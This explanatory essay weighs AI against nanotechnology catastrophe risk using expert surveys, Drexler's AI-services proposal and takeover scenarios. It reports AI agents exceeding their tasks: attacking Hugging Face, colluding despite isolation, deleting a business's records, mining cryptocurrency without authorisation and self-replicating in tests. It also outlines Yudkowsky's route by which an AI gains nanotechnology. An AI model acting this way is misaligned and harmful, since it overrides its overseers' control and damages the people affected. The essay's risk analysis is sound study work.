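Experiments and real incidents have produced different parts of the runaway scenario. In the experiments, AI systems copied themselves across several machines, but people had told them to and had prepared the targets. In the incidents, agents took harmful actions that nobody had asked for and reached outside systems, and in July hundreds of them worked together. But the public accounts do not describe an agent that copied its own weights to an outside machine and kept itself running there.

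The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's computers, much as the parts of a nanofactory depend on an outside supply, and the attack subsided after many of their runs ended on 12 July. This dependence is less reassuring if agents can take over the infrastructure they run on, so the later compromise at OpenAI deserves as close an independent investigation as the attack.

AI agents have also shown an early sign of seeking resources. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an AI agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, noted unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency, which turns computing power into money. These attempts are far from showing that an agent can pay for its own servers every month.

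None of the incidents did irreversible harm on a large scale. The business whose records Opus 4.7 deleted may have lost them for good, and nobody can make leaked personal data private again. But the known damage from the July attack was far smaller than the damage from NotPetya, which did not use AI.

Whether anyone has lost control of an AI system depends on the definition. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that standard, OpenAI probably lost control of some of its agents for several days in July. It did not lose control in the stronger sense that matters for a catastrophe, in which people cannot readily regain it.

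Dario Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a "persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers. None of the incidents so far has produced such a network. The replication tests make parts of his scenario plausible, but they do not show that agents could find enough suitable machines or keep control of them while defenders fought back. However, the tests may understate what current systems can do, because the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models tested came out in February and March 2026, before models involved in the summer's incidents, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.

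## How risk analysts have ranked the scenarios

Tests and incidents show what AI systems can do, but they do not give the probability of a catastrophe. Neither do the heat calculations for nanomachines or the record of reactor accidents. Analysts who want to compare these dangers have therefore mostly relied on expert elicitation. They ask selected people for probabilities and summarise the answers, usually by the median, or middle answer.

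Between 2002 and 2026, AI rose from fourth place to the top of most rankings by risk analysts, while nanotechnology fell from first place and then largely dropped out.

### Bostrom's list of 2002

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up an early ranking by himself. In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) he listed sudden disasters that could wipe out intelligent life on Earth, roughly from most to least probable:

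1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are all living
4. A badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered pathogen
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or grey goo
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as a collider accident

Bostrom ranked natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming lower. He set no time frame and gave no probabilities for individual scenarios. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim.

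Bostrom put deliberate misuse first because he expected a destructive nanomachine to be much easier to develop than a defence against it, and because he shared Joy's worry about access. He ranked grey goo five places lower because engineers could prevent it, for example by avoiding self-replication or by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild. Phoenix and Drexler made a similar case two years later. But Bostrom warned that military demands might override such precautions.

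Bostrom's superintelligence scenario was also an accident. In it, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns the solar system into a computer to do so, killing the person who asked. So even in 2002, Bostrom ranked an AI accident above grey goo and the physics disasters.

He thought the known physics disasters looked impossible under current theory. He kept them on the list because physicists often discover strange phenomena, so there might be a more realistic danger that nobody had thought of.

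### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008 people who study these risks met at a conference in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
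| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median for human extinction from any cause was 19%.

Sandberg and Bostrom said to take the results "with a grain of salt". The survey was informal, and they left out blank answers. Some people may have left a line blank because they thought the disaster had no chance of happening, and omitting them would make the medians too high. Sandberg and Bostrom also noted that people tend to give a higher total when someone splits a danger into parts (the unpacking bias), and that they overestimate dangers that come easily to mind (the availability heuristic). People who travel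 to a conference on global catastrophes are also probably more worried about them than most.

COVID-19 has since killed more than a million people, whichever of the two pandemic rows it belongs in. One event is not enough to judge either the 60% or the 30% estimate, and it is even weaker evidence about the extinction column.

### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, at about one in six over the following century. He gave AI that does not share human aims about 10%, engineered pandemics about 3%, and nuclear war and climate change about 0.1% each. Nanotechnology no longer had its own estimate, and Ord included it among "other anthropogenic risks", which he gave about 2% in total. Michael Aird (2020) recorded Ord's estimates in a database with dozens of others.

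Aird converted the totals into yearly risks so that he could compare estimates with different deadlines. If P is the chance of disaster over n years and the risk is the same every year, then:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

If the risk is assumed to be the same every year, the 2008 conference's estimate of 19% over 92 years works out to 0.23% a year, and Ord's estimate of 17% over 100 years works out to 0.19%. The total barely changed, even though AI's share grew and nanotechnology's shrank. However, a constant yearly risk is a much better assumption for asteroids than for technologies that nobody has built yet.

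James Fodor's critical review of Ord's book put the risk from AI at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's figure, and the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 0.0002%, 15,000 times lower. Fodor said that nobody should take his numbers very seriously and that he gave them mainly to show how much he disagreed. Ord meant his own figures to convey only the right order of magnitude, but Fodor's differ from them by far more than that allows.

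### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better forecasts by having people debate them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants worked in teams and explained their forecasts in writing. They could win money for persuading others and for predicting other participants' answers.

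The results came out in 2023, and the overall figures below are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left.

| Median chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
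| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts and the superforecasters both thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, but the experts' estimate for AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Ord and the superforecasters also ranked the risks below AI differently. Ord had rated engineered pandemics 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction.

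Months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, called this the most puzzling scientific result of the tournament, because rational people who share their evidence should move closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggested that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since nobody would soon find out who was right about 2100. Consistent with this explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

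It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. But the superforecasters had earned their title by forecasting events over the next two years, and many had no special knowledge of AI. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, were already around $60 million. That counts slightly in the experts' favour, though skill at predicting training budgets may not carry over to a question as different as extinction.

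### RAND's refusal to rank by probability

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. It named AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues carried out the assessment at RAND. Their report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), gives likelihoods only where they thought the evidence was good enough.

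The geological record suggests that a supereruption occurs about once every 15,000 years. An asteroid about three kilometres across, large enough to devastate the world, should strike about once every 10 million years. Willis and colleagues found estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to more than 80%. They gave no figure for AI and called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

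Willis and colleagues doubted that asking experts would help much with a danger as new as AI. They also objected to comparing all six hazards by probability, because estimates based on craters and estimates based on opinion rest on very different evidence. Instead, they compared the hazards by how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence was. In that comparison, a large asteroid and an AI with hostile aims could both affect the whole world, but scientists understand the asteroid far better.

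Nanotechnology is missing from this assessment because Congress did not ask about it, so its absence doesn't show how dangerous RAND's researchers think it is.

### Surveys of AI researchers in 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, the group sent its fourth survey in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal the year before. About 10% replied. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the answers predate that summer's incidents.

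The researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 survey. The mean was about 18%, because some gave very high estimates. Roughly a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 25% or more.

Critics had already attacked the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom, and that most respondents probably weren't analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions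 did not specify how AI would kill everyone. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruists. Katja Grace, who leads its research, replied that it was still worth knowing whether most AI researchers were concerned.

Low response rates could bias the results in either direction. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer a survey about catastrophe. But Portfolio notes that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts used.

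A study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds in late 2025. They rated 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

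The MIT study's findings sound far more alarming than the tournament's, but both could be right because they define catastrophe differently. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and experts gave it 0.35%, where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths. In the MIT study, it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

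The experts on the MIT panel disagreed about which risks were most concerning. When they were asked for their top three, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose them. In a much smaller Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, most saw the main danger in how people would use AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. If they are right, a single number for "AI" includes a good deal of misuse as well as accidents.

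### The different routes to an AI catastrophe

Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked specialists to separate the routes. In August 2020 they invited 135 researchers on AI safety and governance, and 75 responded. The researchers had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then say how likely each of these explanations was:

- A single hostile system quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world.
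- Several systems that have learned to seek influence turn against people once they are strong enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people gradually lose influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a war that would not otherwise have destroyed humanity's prospects.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

The medians for these five explanations were between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" got the highest figure, 20%, although most of those scenarios had never been made public.

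The medians for the five routes were similar, but most of the researchers thought at least one route was improbable, and they disagreed about which. Every route received an estimate of 70% or more from at least one researcher. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The first three routes involve AI systems with aims nobody wanted them to have, so they are accidents in the broad sense. The median researcher gave those three a combined 50%. The other half of the expected danger therefore came from war, misuse and scenarios few people had examined. Even specialists did not agree on what an AI accident, the subject of so many surveys, would look like.

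### How nanotechnology left the lists

The main estimates show how the two technologies changed places:

| Who estimated, and when | Outcome | AI | Nanotechnology | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 5% from weapons, 0.5% from an accident | 1% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years | 0–10% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
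| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | Part of a 2% remainder | 0.1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | No separate figure | 0.55% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | No separate figure | 0.074% |

Experts in 2022 gave a lower estimate of the risk from AI than the conference participants had in 2008. AI still came to rank first alone, partly because nanotechnology, which had tied with it, dropped in the ranking.

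The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, also changed how it treated nanotechnology. Its 2015 list of twelve threats to civilisation, reproduced in Common Dreams' *This is How the World Ends* (2015), has nanotechnology next to AI. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020) has a chapter on AI but none on nanotechnology. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) brings nanotechnology back as a short item after the main chapters, next to one about a black hole forming nearby.

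One possible explanation is technical progress, since AI systems improved enormously while nobody built a molecular assembler. AI Impacts' surveys fit this well. In 2022 the researchers surveyed gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059, and by the end of 2024 that date had moved to 2042. But progress does not explain why AI already ranked level with nanotechnology weapons in 2008, when no AI system could hold a general conversation and people were responding to arguments about what a superintelligence might do.

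Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 reassessment gave people a reason to worry less about nanotechnology accidents, but not about nanotechnology weapons. It may have kept the accident estimate low, though Bostrom had already ranked accidents well below misuse in 2002. It cannot explain why the weapons later disappeared from the rankings, since four years after the reassessment the Oxford participants still gave them a 5% chance of causing extinction.

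The results also depend on who was asked. AI Impacts and the MIT group surveyed people only about AI, so nanotechnology could not appear in their results, and Congress chose RAND's list. However, this does not explain nanotechnology's earlier fall in the rankings. Sandberg, Bostrom, Armstrong and Ord all worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so nanotechnology fell within the same group that had once ranked it first.

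The lack of progress in nanotechnology is probably the main reason analysts came to rate its risk lower. Open Philanthropy found that the field's early supporters wrote for the general public before doing much technical work, and dismissed neighbouring sciences, whose members then kept them out. With no active field producing results, a disaster this century looked less likely, and analysts had less reason to include it in new lists. There are too few figures to prove this, because nobody has asked a similar group the 2008 questions again. Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.01% is 500 times lower than the 2008 figure for nanotechnology weapons, and no discovery in those seven years could justify so large a change.

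A scenario that drops off the list can still pose a risk. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the existential risk from nanotechnology at 0.5% by 2100, above nuclear war at 0.3% but far below AI at 50%. Its author calls these numbers "poorly-thought-out".

### Why the order depends on the question

In the 2008 survey, natural pandemics ranked second among the eight causes of a million deaths but next to last as a cause of extinction, while AI ranked next to last at a million deaths and joint first at extinction. The participants evidently thought that diseases kill often but leave survivors, while a superintelligence would either do limited harm or kill everyone. The same survey can therefore support opposite priorities, depending on whether the goal is to prevent the next million deaths or to prevent extinction.

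The deadline has a similar effect. These are the superforecasters' median chances that each cause would kill more than 10% of humanity:

| Cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The forecasters thought nuclear weapons were 50 times as dangerous as AI up to 2030, but only about twice as dangerous up to 2100. Nuclear weapons already existed when they made the forecasts, but the AI systems they feared did not. If they had made the same forecasts in late 2026, their near-term estimate of AI risk might have been higher.

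Analysts can also change the order by splitting or merging categories. The Oxford survey had separate rows for nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents, but only one for AI. Combining the nanotechnology rows would probably have put nanotechnology alone in first place. Splitting AI into accidents and misuse might have pushed both parts below nanotechnology weapons. With 24 categories, as in the MIT study, the total is hard to interpret. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they were all aspects of a single event, the chance would be 10%.

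Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, the median was one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. A member of the institute's staff expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could change a ranking.

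The wording of a question also affects AI researchers' forecasts. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, they gave 2042 as the date when machines would probably be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 as the date when people could automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain by a real difference between the two events.

Forecasters can also shift their estimates towards earlier ones they have seen. Aird warned that many of the people in his database had probably seen each other's numbers. The tournament's organisers gave participants a list of seven previous estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Agreement among several surveys is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent measurements.

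### Guesses and decisions

Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at 10–20%. He also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. In the same article, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one. Some of these people mean extinction and others mean a loss of control over society, so their estimates are not directly comparable.

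Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, was just as frank about his estimate that a failure to align AI puts about 10% of the future's value at risk. Aird recorded him saying, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Dietterich concludes that funders should pay for careful analysis of each risk instead of another survey. This would be more useful, but it would take time, and governments and companies have to make decisions about AI in the meantime.

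Bostrom starts his defence of subjective estimates from that problem. Physicists now know that the first atomic bomb test could not have ignited the atmosphere, but he still calls it an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not yet be sure and had to act on their best estimate. Refusing to state a number would not have removed the need to decide, and it would have made their reasoning harder for others to check.

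Some decisions, such as how to divide resources among dangers, need only a rough ranking of the risks. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. The experts and the superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed eightfold.

A panel's median estimate would not be enough to support a rule with a sharp threshold. IDM reports that many frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and that a risk this high would normally trigger mandatory safeguards. But the median could move from 9% to 11% because a few different people replied or the organisers reworded a question, so companies would have good grounds to contest any obligation that depended on it.

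Willis and colleagues propose working through how each disaster would unfold and looking for places to interrupt it. This helps in choosing particular safeguards, because people can agree on where a chain of events could be broken without agreeing on how likely it is to start. An operator deciding whether a person must approve an AI agent's commands needs to know what the agent could damage and what problems the delay would cause, but not whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 0.38%.

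## Whether preventing one accident makes a technology safe

A safeguard against one kind of accident leaves other routes to disaster open. In their 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued that engineers could avoid runaway replicators entirely by building nanofactories instead. They still expected molecular manufacturing to be dangerous, because people could use it to make weapons.

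Journalists found it hard to report both claims at once. A week after the paper came out, Drexler complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* had reported him as saying "there is nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, described a "far more serious danger" from weapons.

### Why weapons are the larger danger

In the paper's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Phoenix warned that people could use a convenient manufacturing system to make powerful weapons "in unprecedented quantity", which could lead to an arms race or war. He wanted policy researchers to treat deliberate abuse as the main concern and runaway replication as a more distant one.

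Phoenix explained his reasons more fully ten years later, in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). Grey goo requires a factory that can travel and find its own raw material, but a factory that makes weapons can stay in one place. Armies also want weapons, whereas grey goo has no practical use. His examples of weapons were mosquito-like machines that inject a deadly substance and objects that concentrate sunlight to change the climate of a small area.

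Phoenix also expected nanofactories to speed up weapons design, since engineers could build and test each prototype on the spot. A country with a large enough lead might gain a decisive military advantage. Its rivals could foresee this and attack first, or demand very intrusive surveillance to stop the work. During the Cold War, each side could roughly predict what a nuclear exchange would do to it. Phoenix doubted that anyone could predict the effects of a war fought with nanotechnology, because the attacks and defences would be so varied and change so fast. He also thought attacking would be much easier than defending. According to an essay in the Foresight Institute's archives, such a war would probably be "inhumanly fast and enormously destructive".

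The nanofactory prevents the accident because it cannot move and needs a supply of feedstock, so it cannot run out of control. It can still make weapons within those limits, so they do nothing to prevent a war.

Who should develop the technology also depends on which danger we worry about. Phoenix compared a secret government programme with a public community of hobbyists and academics. He had come to think the public community was safer, because progress would be gradual and no country would be likely to get far ahead. Somebody who feared only an accident might prefer a few well-guarded laboratories to thousands of garages, especially if, like Phoenix, they expected someone to try to make grey goo eventually.

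The weapons are as hypothetical as grey goo, since both require molecular manufacturing to work. Phoenix also saw some hope, pointing out that people had left many dangerous uses of biotechnology alone, and that gasoline might once have sounded frightening but starting fires with it never became a major threat. The biotechnology example is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret for years.

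### How much preventing the accident would help

The participants in the 2008 Oxford survey gave nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and a nanotechnology accident 0.5%. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one of them would be:

1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.005) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.995 ≈ 5.5%

Preventing every accident would lower this only to 5%. The survey's figures for smaller disasters give similar results:

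| Outcome by 2100 | Both dangers present | No accident | No weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million dead | 28.8% | 25% | 5% |
| At least 1 billion dead | 10.9% | 10% | 1% |
| Human extinction | 5.5% | 5% | 0.5% |

Strictly speaking, medians cannot be combined like this, because the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Three imaginary participants are enough to show the problem:

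| | Accident | Weapons | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1% | 20% | 20.1% |
| Ben | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Chloe | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Median | 0.5% | 5% | 10.9% |

The medians for accidents and weapons match the 2008 survey, but the median total is twice what the formula gives. Only the participants' individual answers could show what the group thought about the combined risk.

The assumption of independence matters much less. Working molecular manufacturing would make both accidents and weapons possible, so the two are probably connected. But for a person like Ben, the chance of at least one disaster is between 5% and 5.5% however they are connected, so preventing the accident can lower that chance by at most half a percentage point.

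A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the risk from weapons stays the same after engineers prevent the accident. If a convincing safety case encouraged more countries to build nanofactories, and this raised the risk from weapons from 5% to 5.5%, it would cancel the benefit of preventing the accident. On the other hand, the calculation may undervalue prevention. The participants answered four years after Phoenix and Drexler's paper, so some of them may have assumed that engineers would choose the safe design. Their 0.5% would then be the risk that remained after most of the prevention.

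### Drexler's proposal for AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a way of designing AI that would avoid the most feared kind of accident. He thought researchers were wrong to picture superintelligence as a single agent that pursues its own goals and keeps improving itself. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft. One of the services would develop new services, so together they could do anything a general agent could do.

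The proposal resembles the nanofactory in its design, though not in its physics. A free-ranging replicator carries its own factory and instructions, and a self-improving agent likewise contains both its abilities and the means of developing new ones. In Drexler's alternatives, the product is separate from the system that makes it.

Drexler's argument for why this would be safer starts from Nick Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. An agent with almost any long-term goal has reasons to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. Drexler replied that this applies only to goals that extend far into the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and making it more intelligent would not give it one. For a task that ends soon, taking over other computers would waste effort, so Drexler expected that strongly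 optimising a system for such a task would remove this kind of behaviour.

Separate services would also be easier to check. Developers could test each component by itself, limit the information it receives, and have independent systems look for faults in each other's proposals.

If the AI-services model works, it prevents the accident in which one system with an open-ended goal takes control. Drexler did not claim that it would make AI safe, and titled one section "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Criminals could use the services, and companies could sell addictive ones that harm the people who enjoy them. Services that work together might start to behave like an agent without anybody intending it. Somebody could also use the services to build the kind of agent that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

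Preventing accidents could even make misuse worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) says that a fully aligned general AI would pursue human goals, and suggests that no human could be trusted with so much power. An army would also find a reliable nanofactory more useful than one that might run out of control.

### Whether developers have a reason to build agents

Phoenix and Drexler's case against accidental grey goo depended partly on incentives, because nobody needs a runaway replicator to manufacture anything. Drexler hoped incentives would help with AI too. He called the practical incentives for building general agents "surprisingly weak", because armies and companies want the work itself. But he expected that somebody would build such agents "unless actively prevented", because so many people dream of doing it.

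One of his own examples suggests a stronger motive than curiosity. Somebody gives an AI system access to the internet and trains it to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. The system might bet that a share price will fall, and then crash a power grid to make it fall. The owner wants money rather than any particular service, and would gain from letting the system find its own way to earn it.

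Looking back at *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2023, Drexler thought his model still fitted reality quite well. People were using language models for particular services such as translation and writing code. But he had expected specialised systems to provide these services, whereas a single model could provide them all. This weakened his argument that building a general agent would be needlessly complicated. He concluded that such agents might be easier to make than he had thought, and that "their development seems likely", although he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent was more valuable or safer.

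Developers have since built many agents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites a warning by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that AI development is heading towards general-purpose agents. Such agents are commercially attractive because a system that can finish a long job without supervision saves its owner more labour than one that needs instructions at every step.

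The agents of 2026 are in some ways closer to Drexler's services than to the agents he warned against, because people give them specific tasks and they do not redesign themselves. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also had limited tasks, and they went far beyond them. A limited task does not by itself limit the methods an agent uses to complete it. Drexler's argument also depends on training that penalises side effects and wasted resources, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that these agents' training did this well enough.

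Drexler had also argued that developers could easily prevent AI systems from colluding, for example by giving them different roles and no memory of their past dealings. The July agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but found a way to communicate. His conditions may still be the right ones, but they are harder to maintain than his report suggests.

### Harms that need no accident

The war that Phoenix feared could begin without a malfunction or malicious intent, because a country might strike first to protect itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a similar danger from AI. Nuclear deterrence works only if each country can still retaliate after being attacked, which requires some of its missiles or submarines to survive. If AI made these weapons much easier to find, a country might feel that it had to use them early in a crisis or lose them. This could happen even if the AI worked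 as intended and played no part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not claim to know how plausible this scenario is, but they use it to show what a focus on accidents and misuse leaves out.

The risk of a catastrophic technological accident has been compared to an avalanche. It may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Preventing one accident is like removing one trigger. If the slope stays steep, something else may set off an avalanche later.

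A cautious country may not be able to change the conditions that make accidents likely by itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought that the United States would build fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating "at machine speed". The United States can prevent accidents with its own autonomous weapons by not building any, but this does not stop its adversaries from building them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore point to agreements that change many countries' behaviour together, such as the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

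*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their future even without a war. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI systems do more of this work, governments and companies depend less on people, so people lose some of their influence over them. Each step can make sense to whoever takes it, because an organisation that keeps slower human staff may lose to a competitor that replaces them.

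*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes an account in which the economy, culture and states could each drift away from what people want because of the incentives within each system. People could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", though they might not be poor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that humanity could stay numerous and prosperous while losing its influence, and counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain that influence. Such permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe even though no global catastrophe had led to it.

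Drexler's AI services would not prevent this outcome, and they might bring it about sooner, because an organisation is more likely to hand over a job to an AI system that it knows to be safe and reliable.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. AI development depends on a working economy. If AI badly disrupted that economy, companies might be unable to pay for bigger models, and the process could stall before people had lost all their influence. Claims about gradual disempowerment are also much harder to test than a claim about copying files to a server, because there is no agreed way to measure a society's influence over its future.

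### When a capable AI system can look for another route

Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a 2008 book chapter how an AI system with only an internet connection might gain physical power. In his scenario, the system works out how to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. It then pays someone to mix the vials that arrive, or tricks them into doing it. The proteins form a simple molecular machine that accepts instructions and builds better machines, and the AI system soon has its own nanotechnology.

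Yudkowsky offered this plan as one possible route to catastrophe. He argues more broadly that a system more intelligent than people could find routes they had not thought of, so screening DNA orders would block this plan without making anybody safe.

The example also weakens Phoenix and Drexler's reassurance that people would have little reason to build a dangerous replicator. An AI system might have a reason to build one, and might be able to do it more easily than people could. The system would then have built the replicator deliberately, but the catastrophe would still be an accident because no person would have intended the harm.

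How much it helps to block one route depends on how capable the system is. Suppose that it has n routes to a harmful goal, that each would succeed with probability p independently of the others, and that it can try them all. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that each route succeeds | Five routes open | Four routes open | Reduction in the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 18.5% | about 18% |
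| 50% | 96.9% | 93.8% | about 3% |

Blocking one of the five routes removes almost a fifth of the risk from a weak system, but it makes very little difference for a strong one, which will probably succeed by another route. Yudkowsky was writing about systems at least as capable as those in the bottom row. Today's agents are probably much closer to the top row if the goal is a worldwide catastrophe, so blocking individual routes is still worthwhile. A real system might also get fewer than five attempts, because a failed one could prompt people to shut it down.

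*The Veto Variable* (2026) recommends focusing on the outcome, in which people keep formal authority that no longer has any force, rather than on any particular route to it. Either a single AI system pursuing its goal or the ordinary competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe could produce this outcome, and stopping one would not stop the other.

### What prevention can still achieve

Some dangers need to be ruled out only once. When physicists concluded that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, they did not have to persuade later bomb designers to guard against it, because if the physics was right, no plausible bomb could do it. Likewise, if a collider's collisions cannot produce anything that would destroy the Earth by accident, nobody can use the collider to destroy it deliberately either.

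But ruling out ignition did not make nuclear weapons safe. The United States destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after the first test.

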